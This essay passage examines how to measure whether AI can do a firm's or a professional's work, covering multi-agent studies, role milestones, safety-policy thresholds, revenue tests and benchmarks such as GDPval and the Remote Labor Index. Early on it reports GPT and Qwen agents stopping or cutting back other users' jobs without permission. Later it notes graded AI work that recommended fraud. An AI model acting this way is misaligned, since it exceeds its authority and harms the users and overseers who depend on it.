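Group chats and having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and make one coder responsible for meeting them, with permission to change anyone's work. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' agents may respond differently.

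Coordination is harder when agents work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares teams in which each user has a separate agent with a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone. Its 77 scenarios involve sharing a computing budget, booking urgent clinic appointments, arranging group orders and trips, or merging software changes before a deadline.

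With the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64%. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. The GPT and Qwen agents, by contrast, often stopped or cut back other users' jobs without permission.

In the group orders, an agent often placed the order before reading a message that contained another user's request. When the researchers blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the Opus 5 orders that had previously failed succeeded, compared with 46% when they simply ran them again. At the clinic, a set of instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. One of the instructions was not to offer urgent patients an alternative to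 a same-day appointment.

These remedies resemble ordinary management practices, such as putting someone in charge, writing a procedure, and making people read the file before they sign. The results are encouraging because fairly small changes recovered much of the lost performance. But the researchers had to diagnose the problems and choose the remedies, which a Level 5 system would have to do for itself.

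Identical agents can also be too similar to divide work well. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two services and could complete eight jobs if at least six chose one service and at least two chose the other. Groups using each of five models left some capacity unused. They did better when their members received different information. With two of the models, for example, groups did markedly better when each agent was given a different number than when all were given the same one. Employees already differ in experience and habits, so a firm doesn't usually have to introduce differences to stop them all making the same choice.

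### Beneath, beside and between employees

AI may change organisations without replacing any of them as a whole. *The future of the firm*, by Asirvatham and Mokski, describes three places where AI could enter a company's hierarchy. It could work beneath employees, in effect promoting them to managers of agents, work beside them as a colleague, or form a new layer between them. Asirvatham and Mokski work at OpenAI but give only their own views. They say they began managing teams of agents there at 24.

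The essay's main argument is that AI with a broader role is harder to build but easier for a firm to adopt, according to *AI는 조직도의 아래, 옆, 사이 중 어디로 들어올까* (2026), a Korean summary. Narrow tools spread first among front-line employees, who have to fit them into their own work. With a single decision, an executive could bring in AI that handles a whole department. If this is right, AI that could do the work of a whole firm might spread fastest, because a founder could start a new company with it instead of reorganising an old one.

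The essay relies on economic literature and contains no new data or experiments. Its argument also seems too optimistic about adoption, because replacing a department means moving its records, contracts and informal knowledge as well as its tasks. A failed replacement for the accounts department could leave suppliers unpaid, which is more harmful than the few hours an employee loses when a narrow tool fails.

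If a company put agents beneath its employees and everyone's agents competed for the same budget, it would also be in the situation that Paliskara and colleagues studied. It would need someone to set priorities for all the agents. In Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams*, people do this by setting the strategy, which Claude carries out.

On this view, there may be no clear date when AI reaches Level 5. A company could give agents more of its work every year and still have people choosing its goals and answering for its mistakes. Asirvatham and Mokski expect many more small companies as well as giant AI holding companies. One person running a firm with a hundred agents might produce as much as a travel agency with 30 employees does today.

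### Evidence for Level 5

No experiment described here shows AI doing all the work of an ordinary firm. A convincing test would use a trade with many similar firms already run by people, such as translation agencies. Researchers could give 50 AI-run agencies the same starting money as 50 new agencies run by people, and publish a list of all 100 before the test began. Without that list, a developer could start hundreds of companies and publicise only the one that succeeded.

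The test should last long enough for contracts to expire, tax returns to fall due and important customers to leave, which probably means at least two years. Profit alone would be a poor measure, because an agency can make money for a while by cheating its customers or ignoring dangerous mistakes. The researchers would also need to compare the quality of each agency's translations, the complaints it received and how it corrected its mistakes.

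Evaluators should record everything people do for the AI-run agencies. A person might have to sign a document because the law requires it, and that needn't disqualify an agency. But if the owner chooses the suppliers, or adds an AI chief executive after six months because the agency is discounting too much, she is doing some of the organisation's work.

Other evidence would depend on what Level 5 means. If it means one system replacing a firm's staff, a company could give the system all of its staff's work and check whether customers noticed a drop in quality. If it means agents coordinating as a firm does, the team should outperform a single agent using the same amount of compute. This comparison matters because Paliskara and colleagues cite research in which one agent often did as well as a team of identical ones. If it means a firm that people own and AI runs, the owner should have no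 more to do than a passive shareholder, even when a major supplier goes bankrupt.

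## Can a job title or a sum of money mark a stage?

A fair test of whether AI can run a firm would take years and involve dozens of firms. Some companies and forecasters have set smaller targets, each named after a single job. These role milestones are easy to picture because most people know roughly what an intern or a programmer does. Others have proposed a sum of money as a target, on the theory that customers don't pay for abilities that exist only in a test.

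### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025 Altman set two deadlines for OpenAI. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) describes the goals as an AI assistant that could do research at an intern's level by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 the company announced that it had met the first goal.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) limits the intern's work to well-defined tasks done "under human direction", some of which would take a skilled researcher "a few days". Gear Live (2026), a technology site, points out that these qualifiers matter a great deal, because they mean that somebody has already defined the task, a person is steering, and the work lasts days rather than months. It also notes that OpenAI chose and defined the goal, measured its own progress and graded the result.

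The definition doesn't specify a success rate. A system that finishes one such task in three can carry out research tasks in some sense, but a team leader would want to know about the tasks it doesn't finish. The title "research intern" doesn't set a standard either, because it can cover both an undergraduate who spends the summer tidying data and a doctoral student who finishes the summer with a publishable paper.

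### What OpenAI's data show

The most widely repeated figure from the announcement is that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI calculated agent-workdays by adding up the hours its agents had run and dividing by eight. Jungco calculates that this equals 24.8 agent-hours for every eight-hour human day, and stresses that it measures running time, not productivity. An agent that spends 16 hours overnight on an experiment with the wrong settings adds two workdays to the total. Several agents can run at once, and any further agents they start also count.

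By October the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or look after its computing systems.

Success rates are more informative. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, excluded uncertain outcomes, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken. Over six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so even successful agents usually needed help with work that a person could finish in a day.

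In October agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks with no help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that they completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13% in March. When the tasks doubled in length, agents kept about three quarters of their success rate. If they kept the same share over each of two more doublings, they would complete about 20% of tasks that take a person two to four days. Two data points are too few to establish a trend, but this gives a rough idea of how often agents might complete "a few days" of work without human direction.

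The rise since March is also hard to interpret, because researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. An agent that completes 60% of routine tasks and 10% of unusual ones would double its overall success rate, from 23% to 46%, if routine tasks grew from 26% to 72% of its work, even if the agent hadn't improved. Such a large shift seems unlikely given OpenAI's earlier data, which show researchers handing over more long and high-level tasks between January and August. But the company warns that its figures don't isolate changes in ability.

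Some of the best evidence for the claim is that OpenAI's researchers seem to ask their colleagues for help less often. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts to one of the main internal help channels also fell, and OpenAI doesn't think the questions moved to another channel staffed by people. Researchers apparently found the agents' answers good enough to use instead. This evidence doesn't depend on a classifier's criteria for success.

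OpenAI's agents probably meet the company's own definition of an intern, but that definition is undemanding and excludes most of the work that distinguishes a researcher from an intern. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. High-level planning made up a minimal share of that output.

That share matters more for the 2028 goal. Even the automated researcher that OpenAI says it wants would work "under human supervision", and the company has given no success rate for it. In the interviews that The Rundown AI describes, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they were asked about, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.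 One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

### Remote workers and superhuman coders

Other role milestones are broader or more exact. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that a company would take on like any new employee. It would message its colleagues, use the company's existing software, and work alone for weeks to finish a project. It might be a recruiter, an accountant or a researcher. "Drop-in" is a strict condition, because an AI doesn't meet it if the company must first spend six months rebuilding its systems.

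*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how AI might develop, uses a narrower job. Its "superhuman coder" does the coding involved in AI research as well as the best human engineer, but faster, and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. Under the forecast published with the scenario, a company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. Each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 100 engineers would have 3,000 agents, which together could do as much coding as 90,000 copies of its best engineer.

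A superhuman coder doesn't have to decide which experiments are worth running. The scenario's next milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", does, because it must be able to do the whole job of the best human researcher.

The same group's later AI Futures Model (December 2025) replaces the superhuman coder with an "automated coder" that can take over all the coding in a leading AI project. This is easier to check, because a company could send its programmers home for a month and see whether the AI kept producing usable code.

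| Role milestone | Work it covers | Standard | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research intern (OpenAI) | Well-defined research tasks, some lasting a few days | No success rate | Define and direct the work |
| Drop-in remote worker (Aschenbrenner) | Jobs done remotely on a computer | A human colleague | Assign projects that last weeks |
| Superhuman coder (*AI 2027*) | Coding for AI research | The best engineer, 30 times as fast | Choose the experiments |
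| Automated coder (AI Futures Model) | Coding for a leading AI project | The project's whole coding staff | Choose the experiments |
| Superhuman AI researcher (*AI 2027*) | All of AI research | The best researcher, but faster | None of the research |

No company has dismissed its programmers, but OpenAI has asked its staff how much of their team they would give up in return for three months with the best agents. The Rundown AI reports that the median answer among 101 respondents was 40%. This suggests that they find the agents very valuable but couldn't do without most of their colleagues. The choice was hypothetical, though, and a team that really lost 40% of its people might soon find that it had underestimated their work.

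### Job titles in safety policies

AI companies also use role milestones to decide when to take precautions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for AI that improves AI. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it helps OpenAI's researchers, compared with how they worked in 2024, as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Nobody can tell from the job titles alone whether an AI research intern that works on dozens of tasks at once has already passed this threshold.

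The "Critical" threshold is full automation of AI research. The framework gives two signs of it. The first is a superhuman research-scientist agent, again a job role. The second is a rate of progress, sustained for several months, at which a generational improvement in models, such as the one from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024.

In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The current threshold instead concerns how much AI speeds up progress, and it applies if the company either observes or expects the speed-up.

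There is a good reason for the change. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the evidence didn't adequately support the company's case. Part of that evidence was a survey about how staff used the models, and METR objected to its small sample and to the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before fully automating it. For example, if every researcher works twice as fast, a laboratory can double its pace without replacing any entry-level employees.

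### Has Anthropic's pace doubled?

A rate isn't easy to measure either. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

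METR knew this because Anthropic had given METR's staff access to the company. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

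METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results between 1.1 and 2.9.

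When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up shrank to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores indicated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR also guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up. A laboratory working at twice its old pace makes two years of progress in one. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra year, it has contributed about ten months of progress. The laboratory would then meet a threshold for doubling its overall pace but narrowly miss one that required AI alone to double it.

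Under a policy with a fixed cut-off, whether the best estimate is 1.97 or 2.03 can decide if the precautions apply, even though the difference hardly matters when the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

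On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. The statement appears in the company's amended S-1, the document American companies file before selling shares to the public. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current ones.

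Expecting a future model to reach a stage is a poor reason to say that the stage has been reached. It is a better reason to take precautions, since better security can take months to build and is of little use if it arrives after the model that needs it. The statement is therefore good evidence of Anthropic's expectations and weaker evidence of what its models can do today.

METR's involvement makes Anthropic's case easier to trust than a self-assessment, but outsiders can check only part of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other AI developers move faster.

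### Why AI research?

Forecasters single out AI research from other jobs because its product is better AI. If agents help a company build a stronger model, that model can power better agents, which can help build the next one. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict that automating AI research could compress many years of progress into months. If that happens, a regulator who waited to act until AI had mastered every other profession could be far too late.

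AI companies can also study this job more easily than any other, because they employ the researchers, supply the agents and keep records of what both do. Anthropic uses such records to measure something different from OpenAI. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic weights the tasks by how long they would take people, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The 26% is a share of all the work, while OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on the tasks its researchers chose to hand over, so the two figures don't show which company is ahead.

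Researchers still struggle to tell how much all this speeds up AI development, a problem METR (2026) discussed in July. Most tests of AI research skill lack a human score for comparison, and agents may do well on textbook problems without being able to improve the highly refined methods that leading companies use.

Faster coding also speeds up a whole project by less than it speeds up the coding. Suppose a project takes 60 hours of coding and 40 hours of deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If agents do the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 46 hours instead of 100, so it goes only 2.2 times as fast. Even instant coding would leave 40 hours. OpenAI likewise says that in its own work, the tasks agents can't do will take up more of researchers' time, and computing power may limit the rest.

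Milestones in AI research are useful warnings of rapid progress but poor measures of generality. A superhuman AI coder might be unable to run a school kitchen's accounts. Anyone who treats it as nearly AGI is assuming that it will soon help build systems that can do the other work.

### Turning $100,000 into $1 million

In a 2023 essay for *MIT Technology Review*, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test based on earning money rather than on job titles. An AI would be given $100,000 and told to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. It would have to work out what was selling, design a product, find a manufacturer, write the listing and respond to customers. People would step in mainly for legal formalities such as opening a bank account. Suleyman called a system that could do this "artificial capable intelligence" and considered it a stage on the way to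 AGI.

The test is attractive because an AI can't prepare for it by memorising answers and because the AI's expenses count against its result. In their review of AGI definitions, Morris and colleagues like the test's focus on a complex task with many steps. But they consider it narrower than the Charter's "economically valuable work", and they worry that a test of pure profit could encourage unsafe behaviour. For example, an AI could save money by selling a child's car seat without crash-testing it.

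Few people could turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months, so an AI that fails may still run a shop better than most shopkeepers. An AI can also pass by luck. A gambler who starts with $100,000, makes only fair bets and stops at either $1 million or nothing has a one in ten chance of reaching $1 million. If a developer gave 20 copies of a program $100,000 each and they all gambled this way, there would be an 88% chance that at least one passed. Suleyman's rules require the AI to run a shop, but it could still gamble by ordering 50,000 units of one fashionable toy.

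Adding up the money from all the attempts would largely solve this problem. Twenty gamblers who start with a total of $2 million would, on average, finish with $2 million, while 20 skilled traders should finish with much more.

Competition is harder to deal with. The first AI to notice that people want folding umbrellas might do very well. If 1,000 equally good AIs noticed in the same week, they would undercut each other until almost none made a profit, so the pass rate would fall as the ability spread.

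### The clause that priced AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI once agreed on a much larger sum. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which made it important to know when AGI had arrived. Willison traces what happened to this condition over the next seven years.

In December 2024 The Information reported on an undisclosed agreement from 2023. Under the agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, about $100 billion.

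So the figure came from a limit on investors' returns, not from a theory of intelligence. If the investors had negotiated a limit twice as high, the threshold for AGI would have doubled too. The threshold was quite sensible as a contract term, because it let Microsoft keep its rights until OpenAI's technology was valuable enough to pay the early investors in full. It also seems to have required only the ability to earn the money, so the two companies could have argued about a profit forecast instead of checking actual profits.

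They also had opposite interests in the answer. Fortune (2025) explains that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration. Under a new agreement in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI. Microsoft (2025) announced that OpenAI would share revenue with it until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. The announcement named neither the experts nor the test they would use.

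The same agreement made AGI less important, because it extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even for models built after AGI. In April 2026, the companies changed the terms again. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a cap on the total. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), which analyses the company, both take this to mean that the AGI clause is no longer in effect.

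Microsoft and OpenAI, with billions of dollars at stake, tried a profit figure, then a panel of experts, and finally settled on a date, the end of 2030. They had other reasons to renegotiate, since OpenAI wanted to sell its products through other cloud providers. But lawyers on both sides can agree on when a date has arrived.

The timing also affects how much weight to give later announcements. In January 2026, an official declaration of AGI would have sent the question to the panel. By September 2026, when OpenAI's president said he personally thought AGI had arrived, Microsoft's payments no longer depended on whether it had.

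### Why revenue misleads

AI companies' revenue has grown faster than almost anyone predicted. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion in combined annualised revenue by July 2026. Annualised revenue is usually one month's sales multiplied by twelve, so they were taking in about $8.3 billion a month.

Todd's figure resembles the $100 billion in Microsoft's agreement only by coincidence. The agreement's figure is for one company's total profits, while Todd's is for two companies' combined sales, before costs. A company that takes in $50 billion and spends $60 billion on chips, electricity and staff moves $10 billion further from the profit target, no matter how good its models are.

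Revenue growth can also mislead, because the combined revenue of several companies can accelerate even when no single company's growth does. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8 times a year in 2026. OpenAI had been growing by 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic by about 10 times, so their combined growth rate rises as Anthropic's share of the revenue increases.

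Suppose one company starts with $10 billion in annual revenue and grows 3.5-fold each year, while another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, even though each company's growth rate stays the same.

Prices are another problem, because better technology often makes work cheaper. Suppose an AI company charges $40 to draft a contract and sells a million drafts a year, earning $40 million. A competitor then releases an equally good model for free, and the company has to improve its own model and cut its price to $4. If it sells fewer than ten million drafts a year, its revenue will fall even though its drafts are better. Todd similarly argues that competition from freely available models is likely to keep the price of AI below its value.

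A high income doesn't require general ability either. Meta earned slightly more than $100 billion in net income from 2021 to 2023, and nearly all of its revenue came from advertising. Software that chooses which advertisement to show someone is very narrow and can't, for example, draft a contract. Meta's profits also depended on its staff and on the billions of people who use its apps. Any AI company's income likewise reflects its sales team and brand as well as its models.

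Revenue also leaves out the work that AI systems do inside the companies that build them. OpenAI valued the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day, and EconoTimes reports that the figure reached $23,000 at the 90th percentile. Both figures are based on what a customer would have paid, but OpenAI didn't sell any of this use. If OpenAI kept its best model for its own research, the model might do more to advance AI than anything the company sells without adding to its revenue.

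### What money does capture

Money is still a more independent measure than any test that an AI company designs and marks for itself, because customers decide whether to pay. Customers also consider things that a test may leave out, such as how long they spend correcting the work and whether a cheaper program would do. They have to consider cost, which is not part of the Charter's definition of AGI.

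Repeat purchases are better evidence than first purchases that an AI system can do the work. Amid excitement about AI, a firm might buy a bookkeeping agent because its competitors have one. If the firm renews the contract for a third year, the agent's work has probably held up through an audit, a change in tax rules and complaints from suppliers. Renewals, broken down by the kind of work customers buy, would therefore be better evidence of progress than an AI company's total revenue.

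Revenue also directly affects future models, because companies spend much of it on computing power to train them. Todd gives this as one reason to watch revenue. A jump in sales may be a useful sign of how much companies can spend on their next systems, even if it is a poor measure of what today's systems can do.

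## How is it tested whether AI can do paid work?

A more direct way to find out what AI systems can do is to give them work that people have been paid to do and compare the results. In autumn 2025, two groups published tests of this kind, and both described the work as "economically valuable". The best AI system on one test did at least as well as a professional on nearly half the tasks, while the best on the other did so on one project in forty.

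### Building a test of work

To test whether AI can do an estate agent's work, a tester can take a list of the job's tasks from O*NET, but she won't be able to test them all. An AI without a body can't show a buyer round a house, and a phone call to calm a seller whose sale has fallen through is hard to repeat in the same way for ten models. Most of the remaining tasks produce a file, such as a brochure.

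For each task she writes a brief and supplies what the agent would have had, in this case photographs, a floor plan and the asking price. A complete brief makes the comparison fair because neither the AI nor the person has to guess what the client wants. But it also removes a large part of the job, because real clients often don't know what they want until they have seen a draft.

She then needs a brochure made by a person, and a real estate agent with 14 years' experience will set a higher standard than a trainee. Software can check whether each brochure gives the right floor area, but somebody who knows the trade must judge whether it would attract buyers, without knowing which one the AI made. She can ask the grader which brochure is better, or whether a client would accept the AI's. The answers may differ, because a client might accept a brochure slightly worse than the professional's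 but reject a beautiful one with the wrong price.

She also has to count the cost of people's time. If the AI makes a brochure in four minutes and an agent spends an hour correcting it, four minutes understates how long the brochure took.

### GDPval

OpenAI's test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), is much larger. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. These are the mainly digital occupations that earn the most in total wages within each sector. An occupation counted as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, so the test may leave out up to 40% of the work in some of these jobs.

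Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote using a spreadsheet of prices and international standards available online. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with the professional's without being told which was which, and spent more than an hour on each comparison. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models, as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time.

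Any two experts gave the same verdict only 71% of the time. They weren't told which model had produced which work, but some models were still recognisable, because OpenAI's used a lot of em dashes and Grok occasionally gave its own name. Appearance also affected the verdicts. Claude did especially well on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy, and GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points when it was told to check its files for problems such as cut-off text. Clients care about layout too, but a grader who likes the look of a slide deck may miss a wrong total.

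Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a model would save an expert who tries it once, checks the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's time, R the time to review its work, w the share of its work that is good enough, and H the time the expert would need alone. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes, R was 109 minutes, w was 39% and H was 404 minutes. The total is 360 minutes, so a model that produced its drafts 90 times as fast as an expert made the whole process only 1.12 times as fast.

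By the same formula, a model saves time only if it succeeds more than about 28% of the time. GPT-4o succeeded 12.5% of the time, so it would have slowed the expert down. Even a model that never failed would make the work only 3.6 times as fast, unless people checked its output less carefully.

They have a reason to check the work. When graders re-examined a sample of GPT-5's losing work, they rated about 29% of it as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that was catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. The formula treats these failures like any others, although one of them could cost a firm more than it saved on a hundred good drafts.

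*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, says the best score had risen to 74% by February 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro reached that score by winning 60% of its comparisons and tying 14%. With the same review time, an expert who accepted 74% of a model's drafts would need about 219 minutes per task instead of 404.

Many later comparisons use GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, in which an AI judge compares models with each other rather than with people. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gave that model 1,932 points in June. On the second version of the test, Beam AI, which sells AI agents, lists Fable 5 at 1,723 and its successor, Fable 5.1, at 1,853. If the points follow the usual chess scale, Fable 5.1 would win about 68% of its comparisons with Fable 5. The points don't show how often either model matches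 a professional. Fable 5's score was also 209 points lower on the second version, although the model had not become worse.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, took their tasks from work that freelancers had already done. They bought old projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, for an average of $41 each, and added some from elsewhere (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). Each of the 240 projects includes the brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work.

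The projects include architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis. On average, they took people 28.9 hours and cost $633, although half took less than 11.5 hours. One of the longest, at 60 hours, was a 3D model of earbuds with five animations of their features.

Three evaluators decide by majority vote whether a "reasonable client" would accept each AI deliverable as the commissioned work and consider it at least as good as the freelancer's. When the benchmark launched, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, which would have earned it $1,720 of a possible $143,991.

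Many of the failures were obvious. Evaluators found that 36% of the deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. One agent supplied an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. The agents did better on sound effects, logos, written reports and code for interactive charts.

Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, barely more than the 94% expected of two people who each rejected 97% of the projects at random. The figure shows that the evaluators could recognise an 8-second video as a failure, but it is little evidence that they would agree on work that was nearly good enough. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work gets more complex.

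The scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates the update to July and gives Fable 5's score as 16.1%.

Part of the rise in scores since October 2025 comes from giving agents more time and better tools, rather than from improvement in the models. Brand and Burnham report that agents in the first evaluations had an hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. These changes make the new scores a better measure of what the models can do.

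Using Fable 5 isn't yet cheap, either. The testers allowed it up to $150 in computing per project. About five out of six attempts fail, so if it spent the full amount each time, each accepted project would cost about $950. The freelancers charged an average of $633. Fable 5 often spent less than the limit, so the true cost is lower, but a client would also have to pay somebody to identify the acceptable work.

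Software can't yet replace people in judging this work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its scores matched people's verdicts on earlier models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. Detecting this required opening the 3D file and looking around, which is the kind of work that AI agents are bad at.

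### Why the two scores were so far apart

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Tasks that professionals wrote for the test | Projects that freelancers had already completed |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | 3D models, designs, video and audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

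Both tests count a tie with the professional as a success, so the grading rules don't explain the difference. In both, the AI also gets all the information it needs at the start and can't ask the client anything.

The most likely explanation is that the two tests require different kinds of output. Language models learn mainly from text, and much of GDPval consists of research and writing. Even on the Remote Labor Index, the projects that early agents did well included written reports and code.

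Brand and Burnham also give task length as an explanation. Models won less often on longer tasks in GDPval, but the Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the Remote Labor Index stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe a piece of music that a skilled musician would write down quickly.

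A project with many parts is still harder to complete than a single document, because one bad part can ruin it. If an agent had an 80% chance of getting the earbud model right, and the same independent chance for each of its five animations, it would get all six right only 26% of the time.

Poor equipment explains less of the low scores. The testers gave Claude Opus 4.5 a longer time limit and additional software, and it still scored only about 4%.

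The gap between the best scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index grew from 45 percentage points at launch to 70 in February. Fable 5's July result on the Remote Labor Index would narrow it to 58 points if GDPval's best score had stayed the same since February, but that score has probably risen. The ratio between the scores has shrunk, though. GDPval's best score was 19 times as high at launch, and its February score is less than five times Fable 5's. The July results predate GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2.

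### METR's time horizon

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, called the time horizon. The paper's tasks take people from one second to 30 hours. For example, choosing the right file from a list takes three seconds, and speeding up a program for testing share trades 30-fold takes eight hours.

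METR begins by timing skilled professionals on each task and taking the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If three programmers fix a bug in 40, 60 and 90 minutes, the geometric mean is the cube root of 40 × 60 × 90, or 60, so the bug fix is a 60-minute task.

An AI agent then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR plots the agent's success rate against the human time and fits a curve to the results:

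success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

Suppose the best fit for an agent is h = 120 minutes and b = 0.86. The curve then predicts the following.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
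| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 64% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 36% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

This agent has a two-hour horizon at 50% reliability but only a 24-minute horizon at 80%. This gap is typical of the models in the 2025 paper, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. Extending the same curve to 99% would give a horizon of about 34 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

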